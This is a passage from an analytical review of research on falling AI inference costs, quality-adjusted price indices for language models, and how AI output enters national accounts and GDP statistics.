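Much of the disagreement comes from how recently a model first reached the performance level. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a new level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Similarly, when Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Models had reached the lowest scores well before the data began in April 2024, so the data don't include the early fall in price. The rate of 900-fold a year comes from the first seven months after GPT-4o's release.

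Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues also mention technical causes: distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one, and mixture of experts. The pricing and technical explanations are probably both right. A developer can only distill a capability that a larger model already has, so the technical savings also tend to come soon after the first model reaches a level.

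The best-known example comes from this early period. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series reached 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) repeated the example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* to illustrate the 13-fold average, but the cost in this example fell much faster than average. A 725-fold fall in 18 months is about 81-fold a year, while a rate of 13-fold a year would give only a 47-fold fall over 18 months. Even if the rate started at 75-fold a year and slowed steadily to 4.7-fold over two years, costs would fall about 140-fold in the first 18 months.

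Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are much lower than most of those Cottier and colleagues found. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data begin later, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The last reason matters because a line fitted to only four or five prices can be extremely steep by chance.

Their results are closer to Emberson and Roodman's than the headlines suggest. The interval for mock AIME, 5.3 to 25.9, includes the 16- to 19-fold decline that Emberson and Roodman found on mathematics. The interval for GPQA Diamond ends at 11.5, just short of the 13-fold average. Emberson and Roodman's data also run into the middle of 2026, the year of the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, puts the fall over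 the previous year at about 30-fold, based on Artificial Analysis' measurements of cost per task. The decline may have sped up, or the post may only have tracked newer levels of performance.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall in cost into three factors:

fall in cost = hardware gain × competition × algorithmic gain

They estimate the effect of competition by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. Many sellers can offer the same open-weight model, so those who charge much more than their costs will lose customers. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from MIRI, an institute that studies AI risk, uses the same reasoning to estimate the cost of running a model from the lowest price anyone charges. Developers of closed models have more room to set high markups and later reduce them, so a faster fall in prices among closed models suggests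 that markups are shrinking.

On GPQA Diamond, the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5.3-fold a year for all undominated models and 4.6-fold for open-weight ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.15-fold a year, the part of the fall attributed to competition. The same division gives 2.5-fold on mock AIME. On a logarithmic scale, competition accounts for 9 percent of the fall on GPQA Diamond and 37 percent on mock AIME. The intervals for open-weight and all models overlap so much that the effect of competition could be zero.

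Shrinking markups cannot lower prices for long. A seller whose gross margin falls from 80 to 40 percent can cut its price threefold with no technical progress, but then has little margin left to cut. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, asked whether investors are subsidizing prices by covering AI companies' losses. Anthropic's reported gross margin for 2025 suggests that its customers, at least, paid more than the cost of the computing they used, and that its losses came from research, training and staff.

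Tabarrok argues that falling costs also protect developers of closed models, because their best models quickly become cheap to run, which makes open-weight competitors less of a threat. The evidence was mixed in November 2025, when Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the cheapest models were open-weight at low and middling GPQA Diamond scores but closed at the highest scores. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model that reached 75 percent at a very low price, supports Tabarrok's view.

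For the hardware step, Gundlach and colleagues used an estimate by Robi Rahman of Epoch AI that performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year. But they treated this as a 30 percent fall in cost. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much performance, the cost of a given amount falls by only 23 percent. A 30 percent fall would require a dollar to buy 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, times as much. They therefore divided the open-weight decline by 1.43 instead of 1.3. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for chips sold from 2023 to 2025 would make the divisor 1.49.

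| Hardware gain per year | Remaining gain on GPQA Diamond | Remaining gain on mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, Rahman's estimate | 3.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 1.43-fold, as in the paper | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 1.49-fold, the trend for 2023 to 2025 | 3.1-fold | 3.1-fold |

The mistake has little effect, because any of these divisors leaves a gain of slightly more than threefold per year for algorithms. The statistical uncertainty is much larger than this effect, with the paper's intervals running from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on mock AIME. The choice of models matters even more. If dominated open-weight models are included, the remainder on GPQA Diamond is only 0.85 with the paper's divisor, which would mean that algorithms had become slightly less efficient.

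All three divisors measure arithmetic speed per dollar, so if newer chips have improved more for inference than for arithmetic, hardware accounts for some of the threefold gain. But for sellers who rented their chips at the rising rates of 2026, the hardware factor may well have been below one, in which case algorithms and competition must account for more than the whole fall in those sellers' prices.

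### Direct estimates of algorithmic progress

Other researchers estimate algorithmic progress from the computation used to train models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Their 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. In December 2025, Ho and a different group of colleagues estimated a yearly gain of about sixfold, based on more recent models.

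The first of these figures measures something different from Gundlach and colleagues' result, although the two numbers are close. Ho and colleagues estimate how much less computation it takes to train a model, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much less computation it takes to run one. When a developer balances the size of a model against the amount of training text, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A sixfold gain in training efficiency should therefore reduce the computation needed for inference by a factor of about 2.4, and a 2.8-fold gain should reduce it by a factor of 1.7.

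A threefold gain in inference is compatible with a sixfold gain in training. The difference between 2.4 and 3.1 or more could easily come from mixture of experts and better software for serving many users at once. Developers have also trained small models on far more text than the balanced recipe calls for. This makes inference cheaper but training more expensive, so the savings are partly a shift in costs from inference to training rather than pure algorithmic progress.

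Gundlach and colleagues also compare their estimate of a threefold gain per year with a study of energy efficiency by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found a 3.1-fold gain from better models between 2023 and 2025, with hardware held constant. Over two years, that is about 1.8-fold a year, so it supports a slower rate than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) questioned whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. Ho and colleagues' first study implied that training efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments on the main innovations of those years and used published estimates for others, but together these innovations accounted for less than a 100-fold improvement. Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models,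 which saves more computation in larger training runs. Progress was therefore much slower for small models.

Researchers also disagree about how much algorithms contribute at the frontier. *Is there "secret sauce" in large language model development?* (2026), by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, attributes 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences among frontier models to training compute. Kaplan's opposite conclusion, that algorithms contributed more, is better supported for Claude because it rests on Anthropic's own figures. If outsiders have overestimated training compute most for the newest models, studies that rely on their estimates overstate compute's contribution.

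### The best model costs more each year

The highest available score has become more expensive, even though any given score has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model of the day rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on their three benchmarks. This can happen because a small improvement on the best score can require much more inference. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

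At these rates, a company that spent $100 on a job with the best model one year would spend $300 to $1,800 to use the best model the next year. If the first year's performance were still good enough, it would pay only $10 to $20. The range for the best model is wide partly because only seven models set a record on GPQA Diamond and only five did on each of the other benchmarks.

Larger models and longer reasoning both contribute to the increase. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, in December 2024. Running some models through SWE-bench Verified also costs thousands of dollars, though the average cost across all models on that test has stayed about the same. Small university groups often cannot afford such tests. Companies such as Artificial Analysis can, but they do not publish all their price data, so Gundlach and colleagues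 had to recover old prices from the Internet Archive. The researchers want evaluators to publish the cost of a test along with its score.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk about reasoning models, links two trends. These models perform better when users spend more on running them, and the price of any given result then falls quickly. Expensive tests therefore show what will soon be cheap. If the price falls 13-fold a year, a result that costs $3,000 today would cost about $18 in two years. An evaluator with a small budget could miss a dangerous capability that many people will be able to afford by then.

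Gundlach and colleagues worry that only rich organizations will be able to use the best models. So far, other users have not had to wait long for comparable models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier. But a year is a long time in a competition between companies, and the gap could widen if the best results keep getting more expensive.

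A high price per task may also be worth paying. Spending $3,000 on a puzzle that a person can solve in minutes makes little sense, but the same amount would be cheap for a month of engineering. Benchmarks with a fixed set of questions show how much more developers spend on the same tasks, but not how much of the growth in customers' bills comes from giving models longer and more valuable work.

### Progress at a fixed price

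If the best models cost more each year, some of the rise in benchmark scores must come from higher spending. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues turned their regression around and predicted the score:

logit(score) = α + β × years + γ × log(cost) + error

For undominated models on GPQA Diamond, the fitted time coefficient β is 1.30 without a cost term and 0.68 with one. Scores starting at 50 percent would rise to 79 percent after a year at the first rate and 66 percent at the second. About half the measured progress is therefore associated with higher spending per question.

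Spending made less difference on the other benchmarks. Controlling for cost lowers the coefficient from 2.60 to 2.20 on mock AIME and from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. On mock AIME, models that cost 10 cents to run through the test matched the scores of $1 models from about three months earlier, but on GPQA Diamond the best scores under a fixed spending limit hardly rose. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from reinforcement learning, which does not directly make a model more expensive to run. But reinforcement learning has also led models to reason at greater length, which does increase the cost.

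The result for GPQA Diamond does not hold when the regression includes only the seven record-setting models. Their time coefficient is 1.00 with or without the cost term. This is weak evidence against the main result, because a regression can hardly separate time from cost with seven models when both rise together. On mock AIME, the regression on the five record-setting models even implies that spending more lowers the score.

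The reversed regression also provides a check on the 5.3-fold fall in cost. For GPQA Diamond, the coefficient on cost is 0.57 per tenfold increase. (The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but the two regressions agree with each other only if it is 10.) For the score to stay the same for a year, the cost must fall by

0.68 ÷ 0.57 = 1.19 orders of magnitude

This is a 16-fold fall, three times as large as the first regression's estimate from the same 53 data points. Each regression treats the scatter in the data as noise in the variable it predicts, so the first understates the fall in cost if scores measure a model's ability imprecisely, and the second overstates it if prices measure a model's inference use imprecisely. The true rate for GPQA Diamond probably lies between 5-fold and 16-fold a year, a range that includes Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold average.

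## Price indices for AI services

Studies that hold performance fixed track the price of the cheapest model above a given score. If that price halves, a company that buys the best model on the market, or stays with an older product, still pays the same. A price index has to combine price changes across all the models that customers buy. Statistical agencies have two standard methods for doing this when new products keep replacing old ones, and they give very different results for AI.

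### Two ways to hold quality constant

Suppose two models are on sale in the first year. Model A has a quality score of 1 and costs $1 per million tokens, and model B has a score of 2 and costs $4. In the second year both keep their prices, and model C enters with a score of 2 at $2.

A matched-model index compares each product's price with its own earlier price and averages the changes. Suppose products A and B cost the same in the second year as in the first, and product C enters in the second year with B's quality at half B's price. The index does not move that year, because A and B have not changed in price and C has no earlier price. The index includes C from the third year, but it counts only later changes in C's price, so it never captures the saving available to B's customers when C entered.

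A hedonic index uses all the prices. A statistician regresses the logarithm of price on quality and on a variable that is 1 in the second year and 0 in the first:

log(price) = α + β × quality + δ × (second year) + error

The coefficient β measures how much more a better model costs at a given date, and δ is the change in price at constant quality. In the example, one more point of quality multiplies the price by 3.3. The geometric mean price is $2 in both years, but average quality rises by a sixth of a point, which alone would raise the price by 22 percent. The price at constant quality therefore falls by 18 percent.

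The lowest price for a model with a score of 2 fell by 50 percent, so the measured price fall for the same three models is 0, 18 or 50 percent, depending on the method. The hedonic figure is below 50 percent because A did not get cheaper and because B's listing counts as much as C's, even if all of B's customers have left. If B's seller withdrew it, the hedonic index would fall by 29 percent instead of 18. Weighting each model by what customers spend on it would solve this problem, but AI companies rarely publish such data.

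Matched-model indices work much better when sellers reprice old products to compete with new ones. If B's seller had cut its price to $2, the matched-model index would have fallen by 29 percent.

### Microprocessors and cloud computing

Intel used to reprice its old chips in this way. Within a year of launch, it cut the list price of every desktop processor introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about one in five introduced from 2010 to 2012. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) examined how this change affected the official US producer price index, which matched models. From 2009 to 2013, that index fell 6 percent a year, while the paper's hedonic index fell 42 percent a year. Over four years, these rates compound to falls of 22 percent and 89 percent.

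A simpler comparison also shows that the official index understated the fall in chip prices. The average list price of newly launched chips fell 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013, even though the chips were getting faster, so prices at constant quality must have fallen by more.

Byrne and colleagues measured chip quality with test scores on tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. When they used technical specifications instead, the measured decline in prices slowed sharply after 2004, much as it did in the official index. Clock speed had stopped rising because of heat, but Intel was improving its chips in ways the specifications did not capture.

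They could not see what large customers paid. One report put Intel's rebates to Dell at $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007, and Intel may have discounted chips more as they aged. They therefore used only prices from each chip's first year. This also prevented old chips that few people still bought from counting as much as new ones.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has used hedonic models for microprocessors since January 2018. It also began adjusting smartphone prices for quality that year. According to BLS's *Hedonic price adjustment techniques*, the consumer price index for telephones and similar devices fell 24 percent over the next two years and would have fallen only 15 percent without the adjustment.

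Cloud computing, which customers rent rather than buy, is a closer precedent for AI models. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, found that quality-adjusted prices for three cloud products fell at double-digit annual rates from 2014. The Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing Co Invention for the Masses* (2020) cites an earlier version of their work, in which the price of processing roughly halved between 2009 and 2016 and the price of storage fell 70 to 80 percent. Revenue from web services grew 70 percent in 2015, according to NBER's *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018). If prices fell 10 percent that year, the quantity sold grew 89 percent.

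BLS later tested hedonic models on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft between 2017 and 2019. Services that stayed on sale from one quarter to the next never changed price, so a matched-model index would have been flat. The hedonic model for Amazon's services did not show a clear decline either. Its index moved in only two quarters, down 3 percent and up 7 percent, and both changes were within the statistical error. A flat matched-model index therefore does not prove that prices at constant quality are falling.

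### Zhu's index of model prices

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, applied both methods to AI models that developers sell by the token. The November 2026 version of the study uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Most of the prices come from old web pages in the Internet Archive. Each price combines the input and output token prices, weighted three to one.

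No single benchmark covers all these models, so Zhu estimated one capability number, θ, for each of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks:

logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models link the generations. Zhu estimated the difficulty of these ten first and held it fixed while adding the other benchmarks. Only 500 models had both a price and a capability estimate, and the main results use 496 of them.

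The price regression has the same form as in the three-model example, with a separate δ for each month. Zhu ran it on a 13-month window, kept the estimated price change between the last two months, then moved the window forward by one month and repeated. This allows the premium for capability to change over time. In the first 13 months, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much, but in the last 13 months it cost only 1.9 times as much.

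From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 0.07 a year in logs, or 7 percent. The hedonic index fell 0.51 a year in logs (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40 percent. Over the 18 months, the matched-model index fell about 10 percent and the hedonic index about 53 percent.

The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs. All of the hedonic decline came from better models entering at similar prices. At the estimated premium, the rise in average capability was worth 0.58 a year, and subtracting the 0.07 price increase gives a hedonic decline of 0.51 a year.

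Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025. In each of those months, models already on sale changed the index by no more than 0.002, and new models accounted for the rest of the change. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini contributed most in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini contributed most in September.

The hedonic index rose by 0.05 from January to July 2026, with an interval that runs from a 17 percent fall to a 32 percent rise. GPU rents were rising then, which may have discouraged price cuts, though Zhu does not test this. The result can be consistent with reports of sharply falling token prices in 2026, because the average price customers pay falls when they move to smaller models, even if the price of a given capability does not.

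The decline came in a few steps, so its measured rate depends heavily on the choice of dates. Starting in February 2025 instead of January lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43. A single regression on all the data from February 2024 onward gives only 0.26, with an interval that includes zero. The first version of the paper reported 0.73 because it included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages. Among models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero, so the apparent drop came from the change of source.

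The hedonic estimate is a 1.7-fold price fall per year, far below the 5- to 13-fold estimates from studies of fixed performance levels. Those studies follow the cheapest models, but that explains only part of the difference. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above two capability levels set in January 2025, and it fell 1.6-fold a year for models above the median and 2.3-fold for those above the 75th percentile. Several models had already passed both levels when the period began, so the fast early price cuts may have already happened.

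### Why six benchmarks matter so much

If a benchmark's questions leak into training data, newer models will do better on it than their other results predict. Zhu could test nine of the ten linking benchmarks for this pattern and found it in six: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC (school science questions). Leaks are a plausible cause, but newer models may differ from older ones in other ways. The preferred test compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten benchmarks are too old for it.

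Dropping the six benchmarks hardly changes the models' ranking (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.998), but it changes the measured fall in price much more. The table shows the annual fall in price, in logs, with 95 percent intervals in brackets, for three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's capability.

| Treatment of capability | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six |
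|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the range of plausible values (the main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Uncertain estimates moved toward the average for models of the same date | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimates used as if they were exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The decline shrinks by more than half under the second and third treatments. It changes less under the main method, and that change could be due to chance. The main method's random draws ignore prices, which weakens the measured link between price and capability, so the method gives a low rate of decline even with all ten benchmarks.

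A hedonic index depends on the distances in capability between models, so it can change even when their ranking does not. Suppose two old models cost $1 and $2 and are one point apart in capability, so that each point doubles the price. A new model that costs $2 and is one point better than the second then counts as a 50 percent price cut. If the old models are instead two points apart, the ranking is the same, but each point raises the price by only 41 percent and the new model counts as a 29 percent cut.

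Zhu's data follow this pattern. Without the six benchmarks, average capability still rises by about 1.5 standard deviations, but the log premium for one standard deviation falls from 1.00 to 0.48 if the estimates are treated as exact.

Nobody knows which column of the table is right. The central estimates of the price decline run from 29 to 59 percent a year, and even the lowest is almost five times the matched-model rate. But two of the three intervals estimated without the six benchmarks include zero, so the evidence for a large decline depends partly on old tests that may have leaked. Leaks would also distort the studies of fixed performance levels that rely on GPQA Diamond.

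### The price of a completed task

All these rates are per token. To get a price per task, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The results are too imprecise to show whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task rose or fell. Depending on the method and the months covered, the estimates range from a fall of 0.58 log units a year to a rise of 0.79, and every estimate's interval includes zero.

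The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied the same counts to every earlier month. Two-thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count. If a developer made an existing model more concise during the period, the data would not show it.

Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of a given result fell 13-fold a year. That is 2.56 in natural logs, well outside Zhu's intervals, but Zhu's results do not refute it. Emberson and Roodman tracked only the cheapest way to reach each score, and Zhu's series include only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest at some score in Emberson and Roodman's data. Zhu's series therefore omit most of the price cuts behind the 13-fold estimate.

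The OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task and that the effective cost of using AI may rise even as token prices fall. This warning concerns the cost of new and longer tasks, whereas Emberson and Roodman held the result constant.

### The OECD index and other checks

André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) report in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* that the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by about 80 percent in two years. Zhu dates the fall to the 22 months from March 2023 to January 2025, which implies an annual decline of 0.88 in logs, or 58 percent. That is at the top of Zhu's range, but the OECD figure covers an earlier period than Zhu's and includes image and audio models.

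The June 2026 brief is a better comparison because it has a separate index for text models. That index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 51 percent a year. The number of text models on sale grew from 22 to 453 over the same period, so the later months cover a much broader market.

The OECD index is not fully independent evidence, because its data, described in OECD's *AIKoD data*, also consist of list prices weighted three parts input to one part output, and its quality measure also draws on MMLU and GPQA. The index does try to account for hidden reasoning tokens by multiplying the output price by an adjustment factor. The published definition of this factor, final output tokens divided by all output tokens, would make reasoning models look cheaper than they are, so the ratio is probably inverted in the description.

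Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, reject hedonic methods for AI because progress comes in jumps rather than through gradual improvement in a stable list of features. They instead divide the launch price of each of 21 leading models by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the token price fell 24.5 percent a year and the adjusted price fell 38.5 percent a year.

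The second figure is close to Zhu's 40 percent but adds little support for it. The Epoch scale has no natural zero, so a model with a 10 percent higher score does not provide 10 percent more of anything. Adding 100 points to every score would shrink the adjustment without changing the distances between models. The size of the adjustment in this preliminary draft is also puzzling. It lowers the latest price from $21 to about $8, which requires a score 2.6 times that of GPT-4. GPT-4 would then have to score around 60 on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

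Weighting by use may matter more than any of these choices. Zhu had usage data from OpenRouter for 56 models in 2025. Zhu's hedonic index fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights (1.94 in logs) and about 22-fold with each model weighted by the tokens it processed (3.07 in logs). The matched-model index for the same models rose.

The check suggests that equal weights understate the decline, which would happen if customers left old models that stayed on sale at their old prices. Byrne and colleagues worried about the same problem with old chips. But even with equal weights, the price of these 56 models fell almost four times as fast as the main index, so they are not typical of the market. Weighting by tokens also counts cheap models more heavily than weighting by spending, the usual method for a price index.

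### What list prices leave out

Large customers often pay less than the list price. Developers offer discounts for repeated text, for work that can wait and for long commitments, and they rarely publish the terms of their enterprise contracts. If the average discount grew from 10 to 30 percent while list prices stayed the same, customers would pay 22 percent less, but an index of list prices would show no change. If discounts shrank while list prices fell, the index would overstate the decline in what customers pay. One model in Zhu's data had three list prices at launch, depending on where the customer bought it.

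List prices also do not show what it costs to provide the service. A developer backed by investors can sell below cost to win customers and raise its prices later. The index would then fall and rise even if the technology had improved steadily. A company with no close competitor can keep its price high while its costs fall, and the index would not show the fall in costs.

A price index also doesn't measure how much users benefit. When the first model that can do a certain job goes on sale, there is no earlier price for that ability, and the regression treats the model as another point on the capability scale. A company that saves $1 million a year with the model affects the index no more than one that saves nothing. Zhu also leaves out consumer subscriptions and models inside other products, so the index doesn't cover someone who pays a fixed $20 a month for a chatbot that keeps getting better.

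## Estimates of real AI output in economic statistics

Real AI output is spending on AI divided by a quality-adjusted price index. The official US accounts don't include this figure because they have no separate line for AI, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). Highfill and Samuels both work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP. Outside researchers have tried to estimate real AI output, and their results depend heavily on the price index they choose.

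### How the accounts record AI

GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a period, leaving out what producers use up in making other things. Statisticians can add it up from the buyers' side:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain how AI enters GDP. A data center's buildings, servers and chips count as investment. So does training a model, which counts as research and development even if the developer rents the chips. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign company's use of an American data center counts as an export.

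Suppose a cloud company pays $4 million for servers assembled in Mexico and $1 million to the American workers who install them. Investment rises by $5 million and imports rise by $4 million. Imports are subtracted from GDP because other countries produced them, so GDP rises by $1 million, the value of the installation work.

The correction for imports is large for AI. American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104 percent in the first quarter of 2025, but imports of such equipment grew at 236 percent. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment added more than one percentage point to GDP growth that quarter before subtracting imports, and almost 0.3 points after. The contribution after subtracting imports was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average contribution at about 20 percent of GDP growth, although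 their rounded quarterly figures come to about 15 percent.

Analysts disagree about AI's role in American growth in large part because only some of them subtract imports. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* cites the economist Jason Furman, who attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information processing equipment and software, and Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, who put AI investment's contribution for the year at "basically zero". Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* compares the same type of investment with imports of computers and semiconductors, and finds that the two roughly cancel out in every quarter except the second.

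*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates that the AI buildout contributed about 0.73 percentage points to the economy's 2.1 percent annual growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to Harici's *AI boom creates analytical challenge for central banks*. The three Federal Reserve economists count all software and electrical infrastructure, much of which has nothing to do with AI. They also subtract only part of the computer imports, because some go to consumers, and they base that part on the split between capital and consumer goods in all imports. If most imported computers are servers, they subtract too little, so 0.73 is probably too high.

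The import correction can also be too large. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Asia. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that if the accounts do not fully record Nvidia's profits as exports of services, they understate what AI hardware adds to American GDP.

### Why most AI services net out

AI services that businesses buy are intermediate inputs. Suppose an AI company sells $1 million of services to a law firm, which bills its clients $5 million and has no other suppliers. The AI company's value added is $1 million and the law firm's is $4 million, so together they contribute $5 million to GDP, the same as the clients' bill.

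Suppose the quality-adjusted price of AI halves while all the dollar amounts stay the same. A statistician with a good price index would record $2 million of real AI output. But the law firm's real inputs would also rise to $2million, so its real value added would fall to $3 million and total real GDP would still be $5 million. A better price index for AI would therefore change how the accounts divide real GDP between industries, but not the total. The total changes only if the law firm does more or better work and the statistics capture it. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of service industries from revenue, so they can easily miss such an improvement.

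A better index would directly raise measured GDP growth for AI services sold to final buyers. Nobody has good data on how large a share of AI services these are. Carpinelli and colleagues assume the share is large, because few companies outside the AI industry had adopted the technology. Bontadini and colleagues treat sales of access to models, developer tools and AI cloud services as almost entirely intermediate. They estimate that these sales made up about three-quarters of the $72 billion that AI software and services earned worldwide in 2025. Some of the cloud revenue comes from developers training models, and the accounts should record that spending as investment. Even so, the revenue figures suggest that most AI services net out of GDP.

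Carpinelli and colleagues also predicted that new data centers would soon produce services worth about as much each year as the centers had cost to build. They calculated that a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs costs $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6 to $10.1 million a year. That is $10 to $16 per chip-hour, a price for customers without long contracts. Five-year contracts for similar chips brought in $2.30 to $4.45 per chip-hour. At those rates, the rack would take 1.7 to 3.6 years to pay for itself, and the services would add less to GDP than Carpinelli and colleagues expected.

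### What the statistical agencies lack

BEA could estimate the size of the AI industry with a satellite account, which combines the relevant parts of many industries using the methods of the main accounts. BEA already has one for the digital economy. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, explain that this would be difficult because the tables behind GDP lack the necessary detail. The tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blades for woodworking but have no product category solely for AI. BEA would have to use company reports or data from private firms to separate AI chips from other chips and AI software from other software.

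An estimate of real AI output would also need prices. Highfill and colleagues say these would probably have to come from private data until agencies collect prices for AI products. According to Zhu, the consumer price index still tracks software prices by matching identical products, the method that missed most of the fall in AI prices.

Errors in measured prices also distort productivity statistics. If an industry uses better AI than the accounts record, it appears to produce more from the same inputs, and the difference is counted as total factor productivity, the part of growth that measured inputs cannot explain. If the accounts miss improvements in the AI that an industry sells, its productivity looks too low.

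BEA researchers have looked for indirect signs of AI in prices. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found that prices in the industries that used AI most grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in 2022 and 2023 than in other industries, after allowing for earlier differences. They do not claim that AI was the cause. AI probably explains little of the difference, because surveys found only about 4 percent of companies using it in 2023, and the industries that used it least included farming, mining and construction, whose prices rise and fall for other reasons.

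The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for national accounts, makes AI a distinct asset. But Coyle and Poquiz (2025) say in *Making AI Count* that AI investments, inputs and outputs remain difficult to value.

### From electricity to dollars

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates AI output from the electricity that data centers use. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at Anthropic's research institute, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

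The estimates start with projections of the electricity used by American AI data centers. The power each type of chip draws and its share of the installed stock are then used to calculate how many hours each type ran. For example, if a chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt data center can run about 71,000 chips, or 626 million chip-hours a year.

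They then multiply the hours by a rental rate for each type of chip. At $2 an hour, the data center in the example would produce $1.25 billion of computing a year. The result is an imputed rent, which covers chips that companies own as well as those they rent. They also calculate the physical amount of computing from the chips' specifications. The last column of the table shows their spending estimates divided by their compute estimates, a calculation that is not in the paper.

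| Year | Imputed spending | H100-equivalents | Spending per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $36.9 billion | 1.09 million | $33,900 |
| 2024 | $90.5 billion | 3.41 million | $26,500 |
| 2025 | $219.2 billion | 10.7 million | $20,500 |

In 2025 spending grew 142 percent and physical compute 214 percent. The implied price of a unit of compute therefore changed by a factor of

2.42 ÷ 3.14 = 0.77

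This is a fall of about 23 percent, or a gain of 30 percent in compute per dollar. The gain is smaller than the 49 percent annual gain Epoch AI found for new chips, partly because data centers also contain older ones. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rental rate of each type of chip constant, so the whole fall comes from the move to newer types.

The electricity figures are projections published in 2024, so the 2025 results depend partly on a forecast. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales, which they say agrees with the first after adjusting for geography. The growth rates for spending are fairly close for 2025, at 166 percent worldwide and 142 percent in the United States, but far apart for 2024, at 291 and 145 percent.

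The level of compute may also be too high. Epoch AI's count of AI chips worldwide grew quickly throughout 2025 and passed 15 million H100-equivalents only in January 2026. The United States could have had 10.7 million by the end of 2025, but it is unlikely to have averaged that many over the year.

### From dollars to quality-adjusted output

Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of all compute goes to inference and half to training and research, because developers publish little about the split. They adjust each half differently.

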